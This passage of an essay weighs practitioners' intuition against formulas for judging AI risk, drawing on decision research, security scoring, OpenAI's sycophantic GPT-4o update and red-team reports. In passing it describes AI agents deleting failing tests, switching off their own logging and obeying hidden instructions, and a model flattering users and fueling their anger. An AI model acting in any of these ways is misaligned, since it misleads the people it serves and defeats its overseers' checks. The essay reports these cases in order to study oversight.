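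Researchers still use the method. *Using the Delphi Technique and Critical Decisions Method* (2026) describes interviews about how people recognize sepsis. The researchers used these interviews to write realistic scenarios for training nursing students.

### When a hunch deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman became known for studying errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein mostly studied its successes. They spent several years working out where they disagreed and found that they agreed on most points. They concluded that skilled intuition depends on two conditions.

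The first is a valid environment, meaning one with stable links between cues and outcomes. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, so a commander has something to learn from. A stock trader has less to learn from, because any public sign that a share will rise should already be in its price. A valid environment can still involve a lot of luck. A good poker player often loses a hand, but the better bets pay off more often over time.

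The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn those links through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters know house fires well, but few have fought a fire in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the fireproofing on its steel. That building may well show warning signs, but nobody has seen enough such fires to learn them.

Feeling confident in an intuition does not make it reliable. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt strongly that he knew each one and could tell how well they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he had the same feeling about the next candidate. Confidence depends largely on whether the information fits together, and poor information can fit together very well. For example, five reports that repeat one rumor feel like strong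 evidence. According to Larrick and Feiler, people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time.

So asking a practitioner how often she has made this kind of judgment and then learned the outcome is more useful than asking how sure she is. Kahneman and Klein also think that experts are much better at noticing that a situation is abnormal than at telling which of their own intuitions are sound. "Something is wrong with this agent" therefore deserves more attention than "I'm sure this agent is fine", because the warning may come from a broken pattern, as in the house with the basement fire, while the reassurance may only mean that she had no hunch that something was wrong.

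#### Wicked environments

In some settings, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls these wicked environments. He gives the example of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between. Many of them later developed typhoid because he had infected them, and each new case made him look like a better diagnostician.

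An engineer who reads an AI agent's logs only when a run feels off can't tell whether her intuition is any good. Suppose she reads 100 such runs and finds a serious bug in 30. If she would also have found serious bugs in 30 of 100 runs picked at random, her intuition is no better than chance. Ten more years of the same routine would only make her more confident in it. She can easily test it by reading some runs at random as well.

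#### Skill in one part of a job

Kahneman and Klein call skill in some tasks of a job but not others "fractionated expertise," and they think it is the norm. An auditor may be good at judging accounts receivable but bad at judging signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. The psychologist James Shanteau listed professions in which experts perform well, including livestock judges and test pilots, and professions in which they perform poorly, including stockbrokers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, doctors and auditors appeared on both lists.

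Problems start when people carry confidence from one task to another. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will do well and then assume he can also tell whether its stock is underpriced. A red-teamer who can break almost any chatbot may sound authoritative about whether criminals will bother to do the same. Klein's subjects seemed less prone to this, perhaps partly because they faced direct personal risks from being wrong. Engineers and weather forecasters typically refused to judge matters outside their field and knew who could judge them better. A practitioner who says "I don't know, ask the fraud team" gives a small but useful sign that her other judgments are worth hearing.

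### Six AI tasks

The table below scores six AI tasks on how quickly people learn the outcome, how stable the links between cues and outcomes are, and how many cases one person sees. The scores are rough judgments based on the two conditions, not measurements.

| Task | Speed of feedback | Stability | Number of cases | How far to trust a hunch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a prompt that breaks a filter | High (seconds) | Medium, until the filter or model changes | High | A long way, for this version |
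| Triaging a security alert | Medium if the analyst investigates, low if they dismiss it | Medium, because attackers adapt | High | More for "this is an attack" than for "this is nothing" |
| Sensing a change in a model's behavior | High if someone kept old outputs to compare, otherwise low | Medium | High for daily users | Far enough to start a check |
| Judging whether an agent's code is sound | High for a crash, low for a hidden flaw | Medium | High | A long way for common bugs, little for rare ones |
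| Estimating one's own speed-up from AI | Low | Low, because tools and tasks change | Low, because few jobs have a known answer | Very little |
| Forecasting an AI catastrophe | None before the event | Unknown | None | Hardly at all |

Someone who tries to get past a filter has nearly ideal conditions for learning. She types a prompt, sees the answer in seconds and tries again. When she succeeds, she can show others the prompt, so they don't have to trust her intuition. But if she judges that nobody could get past the filter and is wrong, she finds out only when somebody else succeeds and tells her.

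Alert triage has a similar gap. Suppose an analyst dismisses 1,000 alerts, ten of which came from real intrusions, and the company later discovers one of those. The analyst learns of one mistake but has made ten. She gets plenty of practice at dismissing alerts but hardly any feedback on whether she should have.

A daily user may sense that a model has changed before any test score changes. She may also have gotten a few bad answers by chance, since the same model can answer the same request differently. If her team has saved old prompts and answers, it can run each prompt several times, compare the new answers with the old ones, and find out within hours whether the model has changed. Her hunch is valuable because it helps the team decide when to check.

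A programmer can use AI for years, on hundreds of jobs, without getting any feedback on his estimates of how much it speeds him up. When he finishes a job in three hours with AI, he almost never finds out how long the same job would have taken without it.

As far as anyone can tell, forecasting a catastrophe meets neither condition. A practitioner may still know facts that belong in such a forecast, for instance that an agent can delete the backups, but her intuition about the final probability is untrained.

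### When the model changes

Shanteau found that experts do better when the things they judge don't change. A newborn's body reacts to infection in much the same way from one decade to the next. AI companies, however, replace their models every few months, so a cue an engineer has learned from one model may mean nothing in its successor.

This problem is worse the longer a cue takes to learn relative to how long it lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people need 50 cases with known outcomes to learn a cue, and that a new model arrives every 13 weeks. A red-teamer who tries 50 prompts a day can learn the cue in a day and use it until the next model arrives. An engineer who traces two serious agent failures a week has seen only 26 cases by then. If nothing carries over to the new model, she never learns the cue, however long she stays in the job.

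Some of what practitioners learn about a model still applies after an update. An agent that "fixes" a failing test by deleting it is cause for concern whichever model is behind it, whereas a phrase that one model tends to use before it makes up a source may disappear with the next update. Knowledge of the setting in which a model is used lasts even longer. An engineer who knows which team switches off the monitoring program can use that knowledge through any number of updates.

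Security operations centers are a useful comparison because analysts there learn mostly on the job, and attackers also change their tools. Some of what analysts learn should remain useful from one attack to the next. An analyst who knows that the accounting department copies large files at the end of each month can notice a strange transfer on the tenth, whatever tool the intruder used. Similarly, an engineer who knows what a normal insurance claim looks like has an advantage when a new AI agent starts processing claims. But fieldwork in these centers, like that of the two doctoral students who worked shifts, mainly shows how analysts learn, and can't establish how often their hunches are right, particularly about the alerts they dismissed.

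An outdated cue can be worse than none, because the engineer who relies on it may feel as confident as before. When a new model arrives, she can test her cues by taking 20 saved tasks, writing down which ones she expects the model to fail, and then running them all. If the model fails the tasks she picked no more often than the others, she should stop relying on those cues for a while. Twenty tasks are enough to reveal badly outdated cues, but too few to detect slightly weakened ones.

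The fire study includes one example of what experienced people do when a situation fits no pattern they know. A fire at an oil pumping station burned for almost a week. The local firefighters had never dealt with anything like it, and they eventually brought in consultants. They deliberately compared options or had to invent a new one at 12 of the 22 decision points, while officers in the other incidents did so at only 17 of 134. The firefighters at the pumping station also had more time and often decided in groups, so unfamiliarity was probably not the only reason for the difference.

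## When judgment beats a formula, and when it loses

A practitioner who has stable cues and gets quick feedback can become very good at judging risk and still do worse than a formula. Researchers have compared the two since the 1920s, mostly on predictions about people, such as who will break parole or drop out of college. Formulas have won far more often than they have lost. But a formula relies on past cases, and someone has to notice when the present case differs from them.

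### The record since the 1920s

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published one of the earliest comparisons, using records of 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois parole board. He listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offense and whether the man had ever held a job, and scored each man by how many were in his favor. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) compares the results with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists. When the formula classed a man as safe to release, it was right 86% of the time, against 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. When it predicted a violation, it was right 51% of the time, against 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the formula gave a prediction for everyone.

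The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 comparisons of clinicians' predictions with statistical ones in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Kahneman and Klein report that the statistical predictions were more accurate in almost every case, even though the formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had.

In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a much larger review of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 of them, clinicians did better in eight, and the two were about equal in 65. Grove and colleagues put the average advantage of formulas at about 10%. A later review that Recht cites covered 48 predictions and had a similar split, with 52% favoring statistical methods and 10% favoring clinicians.

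A formula is often no more accurate than expert judgment, although it is usually cheaper. Grove's review covered only predictions about people, which excluded subjects such as weather and horse races. Larrick and Feiler find that experts' stated probabilities match the outcomes well in those two areas, so Grove's sample probably leans toward tasks that are hard for human judges.

Even a simple formula can beat expert judgment. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Robyn Dawes describes an attempt to predict how professors would later rate graduate students. The admissions committee's judgments had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48. It even did better than a formula with weights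 derived from half of the data. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committee, because professors could only rate students who had enrolled, and the committee had already screened out the applicants it liked least. Still, a company with no incident data might well do better to list five warning signs and count how many appear in an AI agent's logs than to ask a manager for an overall impression.

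### Clinicians against copies of themselves

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) found that a formula built to imitate a clinician's judgments can be more accurate than the clinician. Goldberg used ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists, who had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from neurotic to psychotic based on their questionnaire scores. For each clinician, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that clinician's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses. Although each formula was a crude copy that included the clinician's mistaken beliefs, 25 of the 29 formulas matched the diagnoses better than the clinicians they copied.

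The gain was small. The typical clinician's ratings correlated at 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical copy's at 0.31. A simple formula based on five of the scores reached 0.44, ahead of the best clinician at 0.39. The copy's advantage over the original still needs explaining.

Goldberg's answer is that the clinicians did not apply their own rules consistently. People get tired, bored and distracted, so they may rate the same case differently on Monday and Friday. He split a clinician's accuracy into two parts:

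accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + patterns that a weighted sum misses.

Rₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis. G is how closely the clinician's copy agrees with that best sum, and Rₛ is how closely the clinician's actual ratings follow the copy. For the typical clinician, the first part comes to

0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 ≈ 0.24.

The copy follows its own weights perfectly, so its Rₛ is 1 and its accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 ≈ 0.31. The clinicians lost about 0.07 by applying their own rules inconsistently. Their knowledge of real patterns that no weighted sum could express added back only about 0.05. (The total is slightly above the measured 0.28 because the inputs are rounded averages.)

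This evidence comes from one diagnostic task, and the copies did not always beat the clinicians. In one group of 181 patients, the typical clinician reached 0.20 and the typical copy 0.13. But Kahneman and Klein cite a later meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth that strongly supports the general effect and attributes much of the formulas' advantage to their consistency.

A copy also needs few examples. When Goldberg built the copies from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they still beat the clinicians 72% of the time. A company could have its best reviewer of AI agents rate 90 transcripts, then fit a formula to her ratings. But it would first have to express the features she uses as numbers, and she may not know what those features are, as the interviews with nurses showed.

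Averaging several people's ratings also removes inconsistency. The average rating of all 29 clinicians reached an accuracy of 0.35, and a copy of that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. But a gain of 0.07 is small for 29 people. Its size implies that the clinicians' ratings had a correlation of about 0.6 with each other, so they shared many of their mistakes. Adding another thousand clinicians with the same training would therefore have barely raised the accuracy.

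### What scoring on averages rewards

Recht argues that the formulas' record is much less surprising than it looks, because statistical rules win almost by definition if everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score.

Suppose that a company records three facts about every run of an AI agent, and that 100 runs have the same three facts. Ten of them end in a serious failure. A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with a failure counting as 1 and anything else as 0. Lower is better. Someone who forecasts 10% for every run gets

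0.1 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.09,

and no other single number does better. Now suppose an engineer forecasts 0% for half of the runs and 20% for the other half, depending on her mood. Her forecasts are correct on average, but she scores 0.10. With only those three facts to go on, she can at best tie with the person who counted.

Recht's proof identifies the best forecast in hindsight, once the failure rate is known, but a company knows only the rate from earlier runs. If an update to the model has raised the rate to 30%, a formula that still forecasts 10% scores 0.25, which is worse than the 0.21 scored by an engineer who noticed the change and forecasts 30%. Recht stresses that formulas go stale as the people or things they describe change. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, but some medical risk scores stay the same for decades.

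Kahneman and Klein describe two situations in which formulas clearly outperform people. In the first, the cues are so weak that people have trouble detecting them and using them consistently. In the second, the task is so predictable that people err mainly through occasional lapses of attention. Checking whether an agent has permission to delete files is a task of the second kind, so a script should do it.

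They also list five requirements for building a good formula: the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, enough similar cases, a benefit that justifies the cost, and conditions that won't soon change. A company with a million routine agent runs might meet all five when predicting crashes. For an agent that quietly leaks data, it may have no reliable measure of the outcome and only three known cases, two of them from a model it no longer uses. The studies in Grove's review compared human judgment with formulas that could be built and checked, so they provide little evidence about risks like the data leak.

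### Broken legs and overrides

Meehl himself gave the classic example of a fact that should overrule a formula. A table of past behavior indicates that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table. A broken-leg cue is a rare, decisive fact that a person can see and a formula does not include.

In the example of the 100 agent runs, suppose the agent switched off its own logging in eight of the ten runs that failed and in no other run, and that logging was not among the three recorded facts. An engineer who notices this can forecast 100% for those eight runs and about 2% for the remaining 92, which lowers her Brier score from 0.09 to 0.02. Real cues are seldom this good, but the example shows why one extra fact can improve a forecast more than even the most careful use of the recorded ones.

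People are too quick to think they have found a "broken leg", an unusual fact that justifies overriding the formula. Meehl accepted that clinicians might spot such exceptions, but he insisted on counting how often they were right when they claimed to have found one. Several research groups have since done this counting outside the clinic.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial and who can overrule an algorithm's recommendation. A detained defendant can't miss a court date, so nobody learns whether detention was necessary, and the researchers developed statistical methods to deal with these missing outcomes. When they overruled the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in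 both accuracy and fairness, which an average over all the judges would not have shown.

Hiring managers have a similar record. Carrier Management (2015) reports on a study of jobs that people typically kept for about three months, where a test rated applicants by color, with green above yellow. Managers sometimes passed over available green applicants for a yellow one, then hired the greens later for other openings. Those greens stayed about 8% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them. The more often managers departed from the test's recommendations, the sooner their hires tended to leave. But managers care about more than length of stay, and choosing a better worker who leaves a week sooner is not necessarily a mistake.

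Judgment has a better record in companies that forecast sales of each product, where software makes a forecast and a planner can change it. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007) draws on more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies and reports that planners changed 75% of them, usually with too much confidence that the change would help. According to *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, the changes improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large changes helped most, and small ones often reduced accuracy. Planners also did worse when they raised a forecast than when they lowered it, which suggests optimism. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, later pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that changes typically helped for only just over half of products.

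The difference between large and small changes probably arises because a planner who doubles a forecast usually knows something specific, such as that a big customer has just placed an order, while one who adds 3% may just feel that the number looks low. Security teams could apply the same test to AI systems. They would have reason to override a risk score if, for example, they knew that an agent could reach the backup server and the score had been calculated as if it couldn't. If the agent only seemed more reliable than its score, they would have reason to look for specific evidence. Nobody appears to have tested this on AI risk scores, but a company could easily do so by logging every override with its reason and later checking which kinds were right.

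One striking success should not give anyone a permanent right to override a formula. Larrick and Feiler describe research on economists whose extreme predictions had come true. These economists did much worse on later predictions, presumably because people who often make extreme predictions will sometimes be right by luck.

Formulas can also make people worse at catching exceptions. Kahneman and Klein want humans to supervise any algorithm that replaces human judgment, but note that operators become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. Recht similarly worries that professionals lose their expertise by deferring to their software too often. An analyst who accepts every recommendation gets little practice at noticing cases the formula doesn't account for.

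### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

A formula can also be wrong about a whole place rather than one unusual case. *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), by the sociologist Brian Wynne, describes an example based on interviews with sheep farmers in Cumbria, a hilly region of northwest England. In May 1986, rain carried radioactive cesium from the Chernobyl disaster onto the hills where the farmers' sheep grazed. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area, and officials expected the ban to last about three weeks.

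The scientists based their prediction on clay soils, where cesium binds to the clay and plants take up little of it. But the Cumbrian hills have acidic, peaty soils, where the cesium stayed available to plants, so the sheep kept eating it with the grass. The government extended the ban and did not lift the last restrictions until 2012.

The arithmetic in the official model might have been flawless, but the model relied on a wrong assumption about where it applied, and more precise calculations would not have fixed that. AI risk models can fail in the same way. For example, a company might take the rate at which an assistant obeys hidden instructions from a test on short emails and apply it to an assistant that reads long legal files.

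The farmers did not know how cesium behaves in peat, and further measurements revealed the scientists' mistake about it. But the farmers did know how hill farming works, which mattered when officials looked for remedies. In one trial, scientists spread a clay mineral on the ground to bind the cesium and kept sheep in fenced plots to measure the effect. Farmers objected that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition if penned in, which would spoil the results. According to Wynne, the scientists ignored this objection and later abandoned the trial for much the same reasons.

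Wynne's study is a single case, which he chose partly because official expertise had visibly failed, so it can't show how often local people are right. It does suggest asking them about a model's assumptions, which they may be able to check from experience, before asking about its final number.

### Security scores as a test

Computer security is a good place to compare expert-made rules with statistics, because there are thousands of known vulnerabilities and outcomes become clear quickly. A typical company has far more vulnerabilities than it can fix, so it has to decide which to fix first.

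Many companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each vulnerability a severity score from 0 to 10. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network and whether the attacker needs a password. A public formula converts the answers into the score. Experts designed the questions and the formula, so CVSS is a formal model built from expert judgment. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead uses machine learning on past attacks to estimate the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains both systems.

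FIRST's comparison covers 139,473 vulnerabilities as of October 1, 2023. Attackers exploited 3,852 of them over the following 30 days. The comparison used EPSS version 3, and FIRST released version 4 in March 2025.

| Rule | Vulnerabilities to fix | Exploited ones among them | Share of all exploited ones | Share of fixes that were exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 82% | 4% |
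| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 63% | 65% |

A company that followed the EPSS rule would have had less than a twentieth of the work required by the CVSS rule and still caught most of the vulnerabilities that attackers used. It would also have missed 1,417 of them, about twice as many as under the CVSS rule. The cut-offs reflect different choices about how much to miss, and a company could lower the EPSS cut-off to miss fewer.

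The comparison is also slightly unfair to CVSS, which measures how severe a vulnerability is, not how likely attackers are to exploit it. The problem was more that companies used the experts' severity scores as forecasts than that the experts forecast badly. But statistics from past attacks predicted what attackers would do in the next month far better than a rule that experts had worked out in advance.

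EPSS can miss facts that an analyst knows. FIRST advises that evidence of active exploitation should take precedence over the EPSS score, so an analyst who sees an attack in her own logs should not wait for the score to rise. EPSS also has no information about a particular company's network, such as whether the vulnerable machine holds the payroll or nothing important. And it only covers vulnerabilities in a public catalog. If a company connects its own AI agent to its email in an unsafe way, that mistake will normally not be in the catalog, so someone who knows the system has to find it.

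### Experts and generalists on AI

There is no equivalent of EPSS, with its thousands of past outcomes, for questions about the future of AI. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which instead compared superforecasters with experts. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. The rest were experts, many of whom studied particular risks such as AI or nuclear war.

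The median superforecaster put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were about 2% and 12%. Participants then spent months debating in teams, with prizes for persuasive arguments, and hardly changed each other's minds.

Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the tournament also included short-run questions, and in 2025 the institute reported on the ones with known answers. Overall, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. For example, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems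 reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters assigned an average probability of about 10% to what happened, and the experts about 25%.

This is some evidence that people who know AI had a better sense of how fast it was advancing. But it rests on four closely related questions, so anyone who expected fast progress would have done well on all of them. It also doesn't show that the experts' 3% estimate is more accurate than the superforecasters' 0.38%, because the institute found no relationship between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risk. Most of the experts were also researchers rather than practitioners.

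### How much weight a less accurate judge deserves

A company with both a model and a practitioner can combine their estimates rather than choose between them, and the less accurate estimate may still help.

Suppose a model and an engineer both estimate the same quantity, such as the number of data leaks to expect next year. Assume that both are unbiased, meaning that neither tends to be too high or too low. The model's errors have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical spread) of σ₁, and the engineer's have a larger one, σ₂. The correlation between their errors is ρ. If the combined estimate gives the engineer a weight of w and the model 1 − w, its error variance, or average squared error, is

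(1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

The weight that makes this as small as possible is

w = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

The bottom of the fraction is positive unless the two always make the same errors. So the engineer earns a positive weight only if the top is positive too, which means

ρ < σ₁ / σ₂.

The correlation of their errors must be below the ratio of the smaller spread to the larger. If the spreads are 1 and 1.5, the limit is 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67. The table shows results for several correlations, and adds a different engineer who is slightly more accurate than the model but makes nearly the same errors. The model alone has an error variance of 1.

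| Engineer's error spread | Correlation with the model's errors | Engineer's best weight | Error variance of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

The engineer in the first row is much less accurate than the model, but adding her estimate cuts the error variance by almost a third. That is a larger reduction than the engineer in the last row provides, even though he or she is more accurate than the model. For someone who already has a decent model, it therefore matters more that an expert's errors differ from the model's than that the expert is more accurate, but only up to a point. An engineer with a spread of 0.5 would bring the variance down to 0.25 or lower, so the company should hire her even if her errors correlate strongly with the model's.

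People make different errors mostly because they have different information. Two forecasters who read the same reports will tend to make the same errors, as will two risk models built on the same benchmark. An engineer who has spent a year watching one agent fail is likely to make different ones. But if she reads the model's estimate before giving her own, her errors become less independent of the model's.

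Hardly anyone knows ρ. To measure it, a company needs a fair number of cases that both the model and the engineer judged in advance and whose outcomes it later learned. Without such a record, the company can take a simple average, but this can increase the error when one judge is clearly worse. With spreads of 1 and 1.5, an equal split reduces the error variance only if the correlation is below 0.25. At a correlation of 0.5, it raises the variance from 1 to about 1.19, so the company would do better to use the model alone. Larrick and Feiler favor averaging about five judges who have shown some sign of skill, which limits the harm any one of them can do.

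The assumption that neither judge is biased matters just as much. Suppose the engineer in the first row also tends to underestimate the number of leaks by 1.5. Her estimate has a weight of 0.31, so her bias lowers the combined estimate by about 0.46. This raises the average squared error from 0.69 to about 0.90, which removes two-thirds of the gain from asking her.

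## What hands-on testers notice that benchmarks miss

A company needs a record of how a practitioner's past judgments turned out to decide how much weight to give their judgment now. AI companies publish hardly any such records, though they sometimes publish individual cases. One of the best documented is OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT. The test results were good, but some of the company's testers thought the model seemed off, and OpenAI trusted the test results.

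### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed new versions of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Staff ran "offline evaluations", fixed sets of tests on subjects such as math, coding and personality. Experienced model designers also spent time talking to the model, which the company informally called a "vibe check". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Versions with major new abilities or risky new features also went through red-teaming. Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users.

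The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. OpenAI later concluded that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

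OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about the change in tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The company had no launch test for sycophancy either. It had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few people's impressions, despite the good results, and it chose to launch.

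The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about the flattery. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

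*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a somewhat different account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. If so, some testers had named the problem, and the decision-makers either didn't hear about it or didn't give it enough weight. Both accounts could be accurate, since a team can discuss a worry for days without putting it in a formal test report.

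The A/B result was also weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had used users' ratings both to help train the model and to check it, so a model that had learned to flatter people would do well at both stages. The testers' unease was vague, but it came from a different source and so was less likely to share the same errors.

Going back to the earlier version did not fully solve the problem, because OpenAI restored an update from late March that was among "the last couple of" updates its chief executive, Sam Altman, said had been too sycophantic. Neither account mentions whether testers had objected to the March update.

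OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. Such tests were possible earlier, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022. The tests should help catch the next sycophantic model, but not a fault that nobody has thought of yet.

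### What a tester's warning is worth

OpenAI now says launching was the wrong call. But the decision should be judged by how reliable a warning like "it feels off" was at the time, which depends on how often testers say this about models that turn out to be fine.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of launches are bad, and that testers flag 60% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 launches, 50 are bad and testers flag 30 of those. They also flag 190 of the 950 good ones. The probability that a flagged launch is bad is therefore

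30 / (30 + 190) ≈ 0.14.

A manager who ignores every flag will be right 86% of the time and may come to see the testers as worriers. But a flag raises the estimated risk from 5% to 14%. If the testers raise no flag, the estimate falls to 20 / 780, or about 2.6%.

Whether 14% justifies a delay depends on what the delay costs and what it achieves. Call the cost of the delay C and the harm from a bad launch H, and let r be the probability that the extra testing finds and fixes the problem. A delay is worthwhile if

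0.14 × r × H > C.

If r is 0.5, delaying after testers flag the model makes sense only if a bad launch would do at least 15 times as much harm as the delay. Without a flag, it would have to do about 78 times as much. So at 30 times, the company should delay if testers flag the model and go ahead if they don't.

The result is sensitive to the rate of false alarms. The table keeps the other numbers the same.

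| Share of good launches that testers flag | Probability that a flagged launch is bad | Harm that justifies a delay, as a multiple of its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 5 |
| 20% | 14% | 15 |
| 32% | 9% | 22 |
| 60% | 5% | 40 |

In the last row, testers flag good and bad launches equally often, so their flags mean nothing.

The result also depends on the share of launches that are bad, and 5% may be too low for ChatGPT in that period. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before its explanation. If the two that Altman called too sycophantic were among them, 40% were bad, and a flag would raise the probability of a bad launch to 67%. Five launches are far too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that OpenAI had more reason to listen than the first calculation implies.

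Instead of postponing a launch for weeks, a company can ask the tester to save the conversations that bothered her, run the same prompts on the old and new versions, and show the answers to colleagues without telling them which version produced each one. This might take a day. The shorter delay costs less, and people are more likely to find the problem because they now know what they are looking for. If r, the chance of finding it, rises from 0.25 to 0.5, for example, the harm needed to justify the delay falls by half.

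### Lessons from 100 products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents eight lessons from more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team. One is that red-teaming is not the same as running safety benchmarks, because a benchmark measures kinds of harm that somebody already had in mind. When models became more persuasive, for instance, the team had to think through how a criminal might use that ability before anyone could build a test for it.

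Another lesson is to start from what a system can do and where people will use it. The same language model could help someone write fiction or summarize patients' medical records. Its benchmark scores would be the same in both uses, but a mistake in a medical summary could do much more damage. Like Majumdar and colleagues, the team warns against testing only the model.

The team uses AI models to score answers and finds that this works well for simple questions, such as whether a response contains hate speech. It is less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, where the team has called in specialists. Bullwinkel and colleagues also want people to ask how an answer would make someone feel. In some operations, testers played users in distress, such as a person who had lost a loved one, in conversations of several turns. Sycophancy also requires looking beyond a single reply, which can seem harmless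 by itself and still be bad for a particular person who has been talking to the chatbot for weeks. Microsoft was working with psychologists and other experts on written guidelines for such tests, which should make some of this judgment easier to pass on.

Human judgment and counting can work well together when a person has to think of the question but needs many outputs to answer it. In one operation, the team wanted to know whether an image generator relied on gender stereotypes. Testers wrote prompts that did not specify anyone's gender, such as one about a secretary talking to a boss, generated 50 images from each prompt, and labeled the people in them by hand.

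Microsoft's team now relies heavily on automation because it has too many products to test by hand. Its software sends large numbers of prompts and helps estimate how often a failure occurs. People still decide which risks matter and what counts as a new kind of harm.

These lessons are the team's own account of its work, illustrated with cases it selected. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not count how many of the problems they found would have escaped a benchmark, or how many of their suspicions proved unfounded. They do mention testing whether a family of models that had received safety training only in English would behave worse in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. That concern was mostly unfounded, as the safe behavior carried over surprisingly well. The lessons are therefore better evidence of what skilled testers look for than of how much their testing adds to benchmarks.

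### Code that passes the tests

Programming offers a better comparison, because the same code can be both tested automatically and reviewed by an expert. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made this comparison with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that people had checked for fairness. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by AI systems and 47 by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch.

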